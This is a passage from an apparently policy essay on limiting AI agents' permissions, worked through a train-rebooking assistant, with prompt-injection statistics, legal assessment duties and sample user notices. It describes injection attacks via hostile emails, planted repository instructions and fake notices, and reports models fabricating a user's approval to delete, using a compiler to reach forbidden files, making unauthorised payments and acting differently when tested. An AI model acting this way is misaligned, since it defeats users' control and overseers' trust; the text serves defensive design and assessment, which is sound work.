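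An agent provider might want screenshots to improve its model, or continuous screen access so that its assistant can suggest purchases. Neither would help the passenger get home. The provider could offer purchase suggestions as a separate function to people who want them, but it could not count the privileges that function needs as necessary for rebooking.

Companies that keep agents out have commercial interests too. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) discusses the European Commission's decision to make Google open Android features to rival assistants. Bologa accepts that established companies gain from portraying openness as dangerous, but argues that regulators should still test whether the security problem is real and examine the safeguards on the company's own assistant. A provider's claim that its service needs a privilege should be tested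 in the same way, because the provider's motive does not settle whether a lesser privilege would work.

Convenience is hard to exclude because people use agents to save effort. The passenger could rebook the train herself, and if that counted as a lesser alternative, no agent would ever need a privilege. A more workable test is whether she still gets most of the help she asked for without the privilege. Typing a code herself takes a few seconds, but copying a list of trains into a ticketing app, as users of the consumer Doubao phone must do, leaves her with much of the work.

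Whether the service needs the privilege can also depend on the user. For someone who cannot use their hands, typing the code may be the hardest part of the task. Access to that one message could then pass the test, but access to the whole inbox would not.

### The four privileges in the train example

The passenger's assistant asked to read the screen, simulate taps in the railway's app, read her text messages and make the payment. Text-message access fails the test because the assistant needs only a single code, which she can type herself. The provider also has to stop the assistant from reading the code off the screen, for instance by pausing screen capture while she enters it and leaving notifications out of the captured images.

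The assistant doesn't need payment authority either, as long as she has the phone in her hand. It can reserve the seat and open the payment page, and she can approve the difference. This also gives her a chance to notice if a fake railway notice has changed the payee.

The assistant needs to read the screen and simulate taps if the railway offers agents no API for rebooking, because it then has no other way to find and press the buttons. With an API, neither privilege is necessary. If the assistant does need them, the provider should confine them to the railway's app and end them when the booking is complete. Without those limits, the assistant could see and do whatever its user can, as the AEPD points out about agents that control the screen.

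The assistant therefore needs only two of the four privileges, and only while the railway has no suitable API. It might need more if the passenger wants it to rebook cancelled trains while she sleeps, because she will not be there to type a code or approve a payment. The assistant might then need authority to pay up to a fixed amount and some way to pass the identity check. The railway could remove the need for a texted code by letting her authorise the assistant in advance, but until it does, the assistant might even need access to her messages.

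This gives providers a reason to describe their functions ambitiously. A reviewer can guard against that by treating unattended rebooking as a separate function, so that only passengers who choose it have to grant the extra privileges.

### Permissions that add up

A provider can justify each privilege individually and still give an agent too much power. Bologa notes that an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply just to rearrange a meeting. Each task is routine, but an agent that can do all three could follow instructions in a hostile email to look up private appointments and send them to a stranger.

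Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. The agent can combine data from all four and take a series of actions that nobody authorised as a whole, even though each connection may look low-risk. Email access is especially powerful because many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read email and operate a browser might get into accounts that the user never connected to it.

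An agent's access also tends to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent read permission, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the new job requires. Microsoft advises organisations to analyse permissions together as well as individually.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a developer who asks an assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project, a task that requires two read-only tools. If the developer signs in with a common type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every project the developer can reach. An attacker reportedly exploited this kind of access by planting an instruction in a public project that led an agent to read and publish its user's private projects.

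That attack required untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out. The researchers propose a system that never lets an agent combine all three in one session. Each permission uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and extra permissions use more of it as the agent gets closer to combining all three. The amount also depends on how powerful the permission is. On the researchers' suggested scale, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9.

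The price also depends on a multiplier, *s* = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three dangerous properties already present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent gives up the permission, because the agent may still have the private data in its memory. The researchers have not yet tested this design in practice.

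The limit, applied strictly, would block even the reduced version of the train assistant, because that version reads notices written by others, sees the passenger's identity details and can change a booking. The provider would have to remove one of these properties, most easily by having the passenger press the final button.

Bans on combinations of permissions can also block legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested such bans in a fictional company. Without a control based on the agent's task, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of three departments' risk-weighted access but also blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that the bans need more finely divided permissions and should operate while the agent is working.

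### Agents without a fixed purpose

The provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot list in advance everything that people will ask it to do, which makes the procedure hard to begin. For example, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes test code that suggests ChatGPT's Android app could soon place calls, send and receive text messages and view the screen. OpenAI could name a plausible use for each ability without knowing which one a particular user will need. Some people the ICO consulted said that restricting access to data, systems and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. Others favoured wide access from the start because context helps an agent learn and give more personal results.

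The regulators hold that broad access needs justification. The ICO says that lawful development will depend on tools to manage access, which it compares to least privilege. The AEPD warns that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with data minimisation, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The AEPD also sees a risk of purpose drift when one agent serves several activities, because the agent may reuse data from one activity in another.

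One answer is to postpone part of the decision until the passenger makes a request, when the purpose becomes specific. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post by Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, describes how this can work. The user makes a request, the system translates it into a limited set of permissions, the agent works within them, and the application deletes them when the task ends. If the user asks for a meeting with the design team, the agent can create a calendar event but cannot export customer contacts, even if it receives an injected instruction to do so.

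Agents are poorly suited to choosing their own permissions. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the tools had more power than the task needed, and the three weaker ones each returned a temporary error the first time the agent used them. Six of the models each used an overpowered tool before trying all the weaker ones in more than 30 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 was among the better models, with a rate below 10 percent, but it was more likely to use an overpowered tool after weaker ones returned errors. It started with an overpowered tool in 5 cases, switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 cases, and switched after trying two in 35 cases.

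Extra training reduced the problem substantially, and telling the agent how powerful each tool is also helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled every tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut premature use of overpowered tools by as much as half, but on most models they mainly delayed it. With an added instruction to prefer the least privilege, the best result was safe completion of 51.1 percent of scenarios, up from 18.8 percent. Because even the best result fell short in about half the scenarios, an agent should not decide how much access it needs.

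Noyan tested having the decision about which permissions an agent gets made outside the agent. The test used 600 written requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Restricting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the risk-weighted access. When a separate model also predicted which permissions each request needed, the reduction rose to 84.4 percent.

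Some of that reduction came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed. The table shows the errors two models made on the 100 requests that Noyan kept for testing. RoBERTa-large is a small model that Noyan trained for the job, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic.

| Error | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld at least one necessary permission | 21% of tasks | 11% of tasks |
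| Granted at least one unnecessary permission | 23% of tasks | 42% of tasks |

Before the test, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. The system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and on average at least 90 percent of the permissions it granted should be necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

A provider could also prepare permissions for groups of similar tasks. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that learns a set of roles from records of agents' work and matches each new task to a role before the agent starts. Under this system, a hijacked agent could do 15.9 percent as much damage as one with full access, and agents completed 78.2 percent of their tasks. Missing permissions may not have caused all of the failures.

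The check takes little time. Noyan cites benchmarks in which Haiku begins to respond in 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, a delay that hardly matters when someone is rebooking a train. Mistakes are more disruptive, because the task then fails or the user has to approve another permission. At Noyan's error rates, this would happen in about one task in nine with Haiku and one in five with RoBERTa-large.

Tasks also change partway through. A user who asks the agent to schedule a meeting may then want it to send out the agenda. Auth0 acknowledges that narrow permissions would interrupt such work, while broad ones would recreate the original problem. Frequent approval requests are a weak remedy. The elastic-privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts.

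These costs should be lower for common tasks with predictable steps. A provider could design and test one set of permissions for train rebooking and decide case by case only for unusual requests. Either way, the permissions have to end reliably. In Auth0's design, the application deletes them, and if the deletion fails, the agent keeps its access. Parkinson and colleagues propose leases that expire automatically, which would work even if the assistant crashed halfway through the booking. But if the railway's app was slow and the lease expired before the booking was finished, the passenger might have to approve the access again.

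## Assessing the risk before a privilege is used

A privilege can pass the necessity test and still be too dangerous to use. Under that test, the train assistant may read the railway's app and tap in it. With those two permissions, it could cancel the wrong ticket or send a picture of the passenger's identity number to a server unknown to her. The provider therefore has to assess the risk before enabling the privilege.

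### What the assessment covers

Most of the risk depends on six features of the privilege and the service around it. The table applies them to the train assistant.

| Feature | What the provider has to find out | The train assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data reached | Everything the agent can see, including by accident | Journeys, name, identity number, and any message that pops up over the app |
| Possible actions | The worst use of every button within reach | Changing or cancelling tickets, editing account details |
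| Reversibility | Whether the user can undo a mistake, and how fast | A reserved seat lapses harmlessly, but a cancelled seat on a full train may be gone |
| Untrusted text | Who can put words in front of the agent | The railway, and anyone who can send the passenger a message |
| Ways to send data out | Every channel that leaves the device | Screenshots sent to the model's servers, text fields in the app |
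| Number of users | How many people one fault could affect | A few hundred testers or several million passengers |

The provider should fill in the table based on everything the privilege allows, even if it plans to use only part of that access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. The railway's app, for example, will accept a tap on "cancel" as well as one on "change seat".

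People can easily underestimate untrusted text because much of it arrives in places they think of as their own. In *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks*, White quotes Justin Webb, a lawyer at the social media company Snap, who gives the example of a calendar. Anyone can send an invitation, so an agent that reads the calendar also reads text from strangers.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic monitored use of its model Claude Fable 5.1 inside the company and reported the results in the model's system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a restriction to get a task done. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation in which the user approved it. A provider that lists user approval as a safeguard therefore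 has to check that the agent cannot produce the approval itself.

### Reaching a decision and signing it

The provider can allow the privilege as it stands, allow it with specific safeguards, or refuse it. Looking up timetables in the railway's app needs little more than ordinary logging. Changing a booking is acceptable if the phone confines the assistant's taps to that app and the passenger makes the payment herself. The provider should refuse to let the assistant change the phone number on her account, even though some passengers would find this useful. Whoever controls that number may receive the codes that protect the account, so a single injected instruction could lock her out.

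朱凯 and 吕品一 (2026), two lawyers who advise companies on using agents, set out a fuller scheme in *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*. They grade each action by the sensitivity of the data, its effect on outsiders, whether anyone can reverse it, and its ethical and legal consequences. An agent may search public material or draft text without approval, although the company should keep logs and check samples. It needs approval before exporting customer data in bulk. It may prepare a payment or refund but should not handle the whole process itself. The lawyers would generally forbid it to delete logs or raise its own permissions without a person's involvement.

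The scheme also sets out who should approve. The business manager, the legal and compliance teams and the security team jointly approve requests involving sensitive personal information. A payment request goes from the requesting department to the finance department, and also to senior management if it exceeds a set amount. An agent provider could apply the same principle to privileges. The product team knows best what the function does, but it also wants to launch, so a security or privacy officer should have to approve as well. A senior manager can then take personal responsibility for any remaining risk.

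A signature achieves little if the safeguards exist only as instructions to the model. 朱 and 吕 point out that a model may lose track of an instruction during a long task, or an injected one may override it, while the tool it was told not to use stays available. They want the system to block a high-risk action by default until someone approves it. The assessment should therefore name the control that enforces each safeguard, such as a phone setting that stops the assistant from tapping outside the railway's app.

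Ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI in March 2026. 朱 and 吕 read the measures as a way to decide whether a type of agent may launch and how much autonomy it may have, while approvals during use enforce those limits. Refusals, errors and complaints from use become evidence for the next review.

The strictness of the safeguards should depend on what the provider finds in its risk assessment. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, made this point about China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The government released the framework in September 2026, and it gives agents more attention than earlier versions did. It is voluntary, but Wen expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

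### When the law requires an assessment

Part of this work is a legal duty in China and the European Union. Article 55 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it does any of the following:

- handles sensitive personal information;
- uses personal information for automated decision-making;
- entrusts personal information to a contractor, gives it to another company or makes it public;
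- sends personal information abroad;
- handles personal information in another way that has a major effect on individuals.

Few providers of screen-operating agents could plausibly claim that Article 55 does not apply to them. The article sets no minimum number of users, and an agent that reads the whole screen will meet the first condition as soon as someone opens a banking app. The train assistant is a narrower case, but a record of someone's journeys may count as location tracking, which the law treats as sensitive. Sending screenshots to another company's model also requires an assessment, whatever the screenshots show.

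Article 56 requires the company to assess whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the handling affects people's rights and what security risks it creates, and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The company must keep the report and a record of the handling for at least three years. The report must therefore cover both necessity and risk, and a regulator who asks for it can check both.

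Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the trigger is the level of risk. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. The article names three cases that always qualify:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
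- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

Rebooking a train matches none of these, so the provider has to apply the general test. EU regulators have published nine criteria for it, including sensitive data, large scale and innovative technology, and expect an assessment in most cases that meet two. An assistant that reads the screens of a million people would probably meet all three. A trial with 50 employees might not need an assessment under EU law, but the same trial in China would if the screenshots showed bank balances.

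A GDPR assessment must contain a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, a judgment of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures planned against those risks. The organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected. If the risk would remain high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before processing starts. Articles 55 and 56 of the Chinese law do not require this consultation. In the EU, an organisation that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

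When either law applies, the provider can and should count financial loss among the effects on people. But a compliance team working from a privacy template may describe the screenshots in detail and barely mention the taps, which can do more immediate damage. Neither law requires the provider to publish its assessment, so users generally cannot see how it judged the risk.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick check for one especially dangerous kind of design. Meta took inspiration from a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and from the programmer Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta". An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

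- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties may run only if a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to validate them. The design by Parkinson and colleagues in the previous section is stricter because it never allows the third property.

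In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The developer can let the assistant read emails only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or have a person check each draft before it goes out.

The train assistant has all three. It reads notices and pop-up messages that strangers may have written (A), it is signed in to an account that contains the passenger's identity details (B), and it can change her booking (C). The provider can remove A by letting the assistant see only the railway's own pages. The phone would then have to keep notifications out of the captured images, and the railway would have to keep third-party text, such as advertisements, out of its app. Without B, the assistant could search timetables but could not open the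 passenger's booking, so she would have to do most of the work herself.

The remaining option is to restrict C, as Meta does in its example of a travel assistant. The user confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may open only links that come from trusted sources. The restriction on links matters because an agent can leak data just by requesting a web page whose address contains that data. The passenger's assistant could find a train and fill in the form, then stop so that she can check the train and the price before pressing the button herself.

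Meta also lets an agent change its combination of properties partway through a session. An agent might begin with open access to the web and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The train assistant could look for disruption news online, then sign in to the railway account with its web access off. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the first stage is still in the model's context during the second.

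The rule is hard to apply to unattended rebooking because the passenger is asleep when the assistant needs her approval. Meta acknowledges that background tasks like this are difficult cases. The provider would need another form of validation, such as a payment system that pays only the railway and rejects any payment above 100 yuan. This would protect her money, but an injected instruction could still make the assistant book the wrong train.

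The rule counts properties without measuring how serious each one is, so an assistant that can see a seat preference and one that can see a bank balance both have property B. An agent with only two properties can still press the wrong button, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not protect against mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule works best early in an assessment, when assessors can use it to identify a design that needs supervision before they estimate any probabilities.

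### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers now publish figures on prompt injection that a provider can use as a starting point. Most of the recent figures are in Anthropic and OpenAI system cards from September 2026, and several rely on tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

These cards report results in two ways. Gray Swan's main benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and screen operation, measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's other tests report the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table gives results from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Extra safeguards" are separate defences around the model, such as software that checks incoming text for injected instructions.

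| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, all settings | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, screen operation only | 15 | 4.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, all settings | 15 | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Screen operation, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
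| Claude Sonnet 5 | Screen operation, adaptive attacker | 200 | 2.25% of attempts, 4 of 14 scenarios | 1.46%, 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

Results for Fable 5.1 range from below 0.1 percent to above 50 percent. A provider that quoted "1 percent" in its assessment would be accurate about one benchmark but would misstate the risk to a coding agent. Screen operation was the weakest of the three settings for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and most phone assistants depend on it. Gray Swan also tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, but not on screen operation.

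The number of attempts matters almost as much as the setting. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 percent. Attacks must therefore have succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so a provider cannot calculate the risk of many attempts from the success rate of one.

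Safeguards around the model can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that, in tests Anthropic published in May, they cut the success rate of attempts against a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent. They had no measurable effect for Fable 5.1 in screen operation, where it had let through only two of 2,800 attempts without them.

Tests like these can overstate the everyday danger. Anthropic notes that its adaptive attackers train on the same scenarios they will face, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target works and risks detection with every attempt. But attackers can make many attempts against a popular assistant without any one user noticing. A hostile notice that reaches 200 passengers, for example, amounts to 200 attempts.

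An agent may also make an unwanted payment without any injected text. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces designed to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8 percent, which fell to 4.3 percent when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user first. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell further, from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 percent without it and 4.5 percent with it.

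### Estimating the loss

A provider can combine such a rate with figures on its own service to estimate the expected loss. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose passengers give the train assistant 10,000 tasks a month, 1 percent of the tasks bring it to a malicious page, 2 percent of those attacks succeed, and each success costs the passenger 200 yuan:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 200 = 400 yuan a month

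If a safeguard stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, the expected loss falls from 400 yuan to 40 yuan. The provider can compare the 360 yuan saved with the cost of the safeguard, including losses from tasks it wrongly blocks.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The monthly loss would be 14 yuan at Fable 5.1's rate in the screen-operation test, 0.07 percent, but about 11,400 yuan at its rate against the stronger coding attacker, 56.87 percent. Neither test resembles train rebooking closely enough to provide a reliable rate, so the provider needs to test the assistant it plans to release, with the same permissions and safeguards. The share of tasks that encounter a malicious page is even harder to estimate, because a new service has no records of its own and attackers may take more interest in it once it can make payments.

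An average of 200 yuan can also hide a few very large losses. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost the passenger 100 yuan each, and the remaining one empties a savings account holding 100,000 yuan. The average is still about 200 yuan, and the expected loss is still about 400 yuan a month. At two successful attacks a month, the provider would expect an emptied account about once in 42 years and might reasonably ignore the risk. If it handled 5 million tasks a month, it would expect one every month.

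For the same reason, the safeguard may look better than it is. If it stops nine in ten of the small thefts but never the large one, it still stops about nine in ten attacks, but the expected loss falls only to about 220 yuan a month, rather than to 40. A provider should estimate severe losses separately and put a hard limit on them, for example by capping payments, even if the average looks trivial. The average also spreads the loss over every task, at 0.04 yuan each, although one person bears the actual loss.

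Attacks can also arrive together. A hostile message on a popular travel site might reach thousands of assistants in one afternoon, after months without an attack. Some harms, such as the leak of a medical message or private conversation, have no sensible price to enter in the formula, so the provider has to describe them in words and decide whether any safeguard makes them acceptable.

### When to repeat the assessment

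Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to review its processing, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. China's Article 55 requires an assessment before handling begins, so a provider that starts a new kind of handling covered by the article needs a new one. In practice, three changes should prompt a provider to reassess the risk, and it should also do so at regular intervals even if the product has not changed.

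Switching an agent to a new model may immediately make the same permissions safer or more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But in tests without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A provider that checked only the injection results would miss this. A newer model can also be easier to hijack. In the browser tests without safeguards, 2.64 percent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.28 percent against the earlier Sonnet 5.

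The model can also change without the provider choosing a new one. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, such as Opus 4.8. In the browser tests, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this had happened. The provider has to assess every model that may answer, including any that its supplier substitutes.

A new tool can make an acceptable design dangerous. If the train assistant becomes able to email an itinerary to a colleague, it can send data out in a way the first assessment did not consider. A tool can also give an agent more access than its purpose suggests. During an outside test, Fable 5.1 had access to a compiler, a program that turns code into software. Once in thousands of trials, it used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach.

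New data may be more sensitive or less trustworthy than what the agent read before. Connecting the passenger's calendar would show the assistant her medical appointments and let strangers send it text through invitations. The provider should also reassess the risk when the number of users grows sharply or an incident exposes a weakness.

Periodic review is necessary because attackers improve. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its coding attacker and ran it against the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with no extra safeguards, compared with 2.68 percent for the earlier attacker. A provider's risk assessment that was accurate for the earlier attacker would have been badly wrong for the stronger one, even if the provider had not changed its own code.

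Repeating the whole assessment for every minor update would be wasteful. A provider can instead run a fixed set of tests on each new version and reopen the written assessment if a result crosses a limit or the answer to any of the six questions in the first table changes.

### Self-assessment and outside review

The company that wants to use the privilege usually also chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and signs off on the result, so it can reach a convenient answer without falsifying anything. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered prompt injection only in connectors to other services and used attacks OpenAI already knew about. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent that operates a screen would resist prompt injection.

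An unwritten pass mark causes a similar problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed Anthropic's November card for its newest models. He agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. An agent provider could avoid this objection by recording its limit before testing, such as refusing the privilege if more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

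Outside testers can find problems that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught the compiler incident and several more serious recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. After the compiler incident, the testing partner searched its records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed. Gray Swan's benchmark has the further advantages of putting models from competing companies through similar attacks and of including government institutes in Britain and the United States among its designers.

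Outside testing is not fully independent when the developer controls access and publication. Anthropic requires outside testers to keep certain safety filters on. It also says it needs a third party's approval to fully describe two other observations by partners. Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some earlier results because it had left the models' step-by-step reasoning on in tests meant to run without it.

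Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of one set of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this changes the model's behaviour. An outside tester faces the same difficulty, so a provider also needs to monitor the agent after release.

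In a webinar covered by White, Webb said that logs of an agent's decisions might have to be disclosed in a lawsuit. A candid risk assessment could likewise become evidence against the provider that wrote it, which gives providers a reason to write vague ones. A regulator can counter this by treating a missing or empty assessment as a breach in itself, as the GDPR allows.

Chinese regulators can order an outside audit under Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law if they find a substantial risk in a company's handling of personal information, or after a security incident. Such an audit may come too late to affect the decision to use a privilege. For outside review to influence that decision, the provider has to arrange it before launch and give the reviewer the same software, permissions and settings that users will get.

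## Telling users what the privilege exposes them to

Users generally can't see the provider's risk assessment, so they depend on the on-screen notice to learn how a privilege could harm them. The rail passenger may have a minute on a station platform to learn enough from it to decide whether to let the assistant read the railway's app and tap in it.

### What the user needs to know

A risk disclosure should start with what the agent will be able to see and do. Like the risk assessment, it has to cover everything the privilege allows. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for its desktop agent, separates tools that read from tools that act. According to the page, the damage when something goes wrong depends "almost entirely" on what the agent can read and what it may do.

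The user also needs to know which data leaves the device and who receives it. Screenshots of a booking page, for example, may go to an AI model provider the user has never heard of. The notice should name that company and state where its servers are and how long it keeps the screenshots before deleting them.

The provider should describe each risk as something that could happen to the user. For example, the provider of a travel assistant should warn that a fake notice could make the assistant cancel the user's ticket, because most passengers can weigh that risk and few would be helped by the term "prompt injection". The provider should also say which of these events the user cannot reverse.

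Providers need to describe safeguards carefully, because some limits are technically enforced and others depend on the agent following instructions. If the phone blocks taps outside the railway's app, the provider can write that the assistant cannot tap elsewhere. If the provider has only instructed the model to stay in the app, it should write that the assistant is meant to stay there but might not. Finally, the provider should explain how to stop the agent during a task and how to end its access afterwards.

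Many privacy notices describe only what a company intends to do with data, whereas a risk warning also covers unintended events. "We process screen content to complete your request" may be accurate, but it does not warn the passenger that their seat could be cancelled.

### Notice duties in law

Before a company handles personal information, Article 17 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to tell people who it is, how to contact it, why and how it will handle the information, which types it will handle, how long it will keep them and how people can exercise their rights. The company must do so prominently, truthfully and completely, in language that is easy to understand, and tell people if any of these details change.

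Article 30 comes closer to requiring a risk warning. A company must explain why it handles sensitive information and how this affects the person's rights and interests. A provider could try to satisfy that with a sentence about possible effects on privacy, which would give the passenger little basis for judging the risk.

Article 23 requires a provider to name any other business that receives the data for its own purposes. It may not require the provider to name a model company that only processes screenshots on the provider's instructions, because such a company counts as a contractor. If the recipient is outside mainland China, however, Article 39 requires the provider to give users the recipient's name and contact details.

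In the EU, Article 13 of the GDPR requires similar information when an organisation collects data from someone, including the legal basis for processing the data, any transfer outside the European Economic Area and the right to withdraw consent. The organisation may list categories of recipients instead of names. Article 12 requires notices to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Recital 39 adds that people should learn of the "risks, rules, safeguards and rights" in relation to the processing of their data, but recitals aren't binding and only help courts interpret the regulation. Article 49 is binding and does require a risk warning in one case. If an organisation relies on explicit consent to send data to a country without adequate protection, it must first explain the possible risks of the transfer.

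Hong Kong's notice duties protect the people whose data an organisation collects, such as the customers of a travel company that uses an agent. The company must tell them what it will use the data for, the classes of people who may receive it, whether they have to supply it, and their rights to see and correct it. The PCPD suggests that organisations also state the region where they store or process the data.

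These rules deal with information about people, so they apply more clearly to the assistant's screenshots than to its taps. China's consumer protection law may partly cover the taps. Article 18 requires a business to give a truthful explanation and a clear warning when a product or service may endanger people or their property, and to explain how to prevent the harm. An agent that can cancel tickets or spend money plausibly falls within that wording, although a court would have to decide how far the duty extends to software.

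### Two notices for the train assistant

A provider could ask for access to the railway's app like this:

> To give you a better experience, the assistant needs screen and accessibility permissions. We may process relevant information in line with our Privacy Policy. AI can make mistakes. Tap "Agree" to continue.

It could also write the following, in which the company, the country and the 30 days are invented:

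> **Let the assistant rebook trains in the railway app?** It will see everything the app shows, including your name, ID number and journeys. It can press buttons there, including "cancel ticket". It sends pictures of the app to Northlake AI in Singapore, which deletes them after 30 days. It could misread a page or be misled by a fake notice, and might then cancel the wrong ticket. If the train is full, you may not get your seat back. Your phone stops it from using other apps and blocks the payment button. You pay and type security codes yourself, and it takes no pictures while you do this. You can press "Stop" at the top of the screen to interrupt it. You can also remove its access under Settings > Assistant > Railway. Neither step will restore a cancelled ticket or recall pictures already sent.

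Even if every sentence in the first notice is true, the passenger learns the names of two permissions but not what they let the assistant do. "Relevant information" might mean one booking or every chat on the phone, and "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a wrong restaurant tip and a lost seat.

With the second notice she can change her behaviour. She might use the assistant for an ordinary commute but rebook by hand when she has the last seat before a holiday. She can also check some of the notice's statements, which makes it easier to prove one false. The provider therefore has to make sure they are true on every phone. For example, if she has turned on password-free payment in the railway's app, the assistant could pay for a ticket with one tap. The provider could not promise that only she makes payments unless the phone blocked the assistant from pressing that button.

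### Do people read and understand these notices?

Much of the early evidence comes from Android phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others in person. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel.

In the survey, 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the interviews, the researchers asked 24 people to install a coupon app and did not mention permissions. Four looked at the permission list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed.

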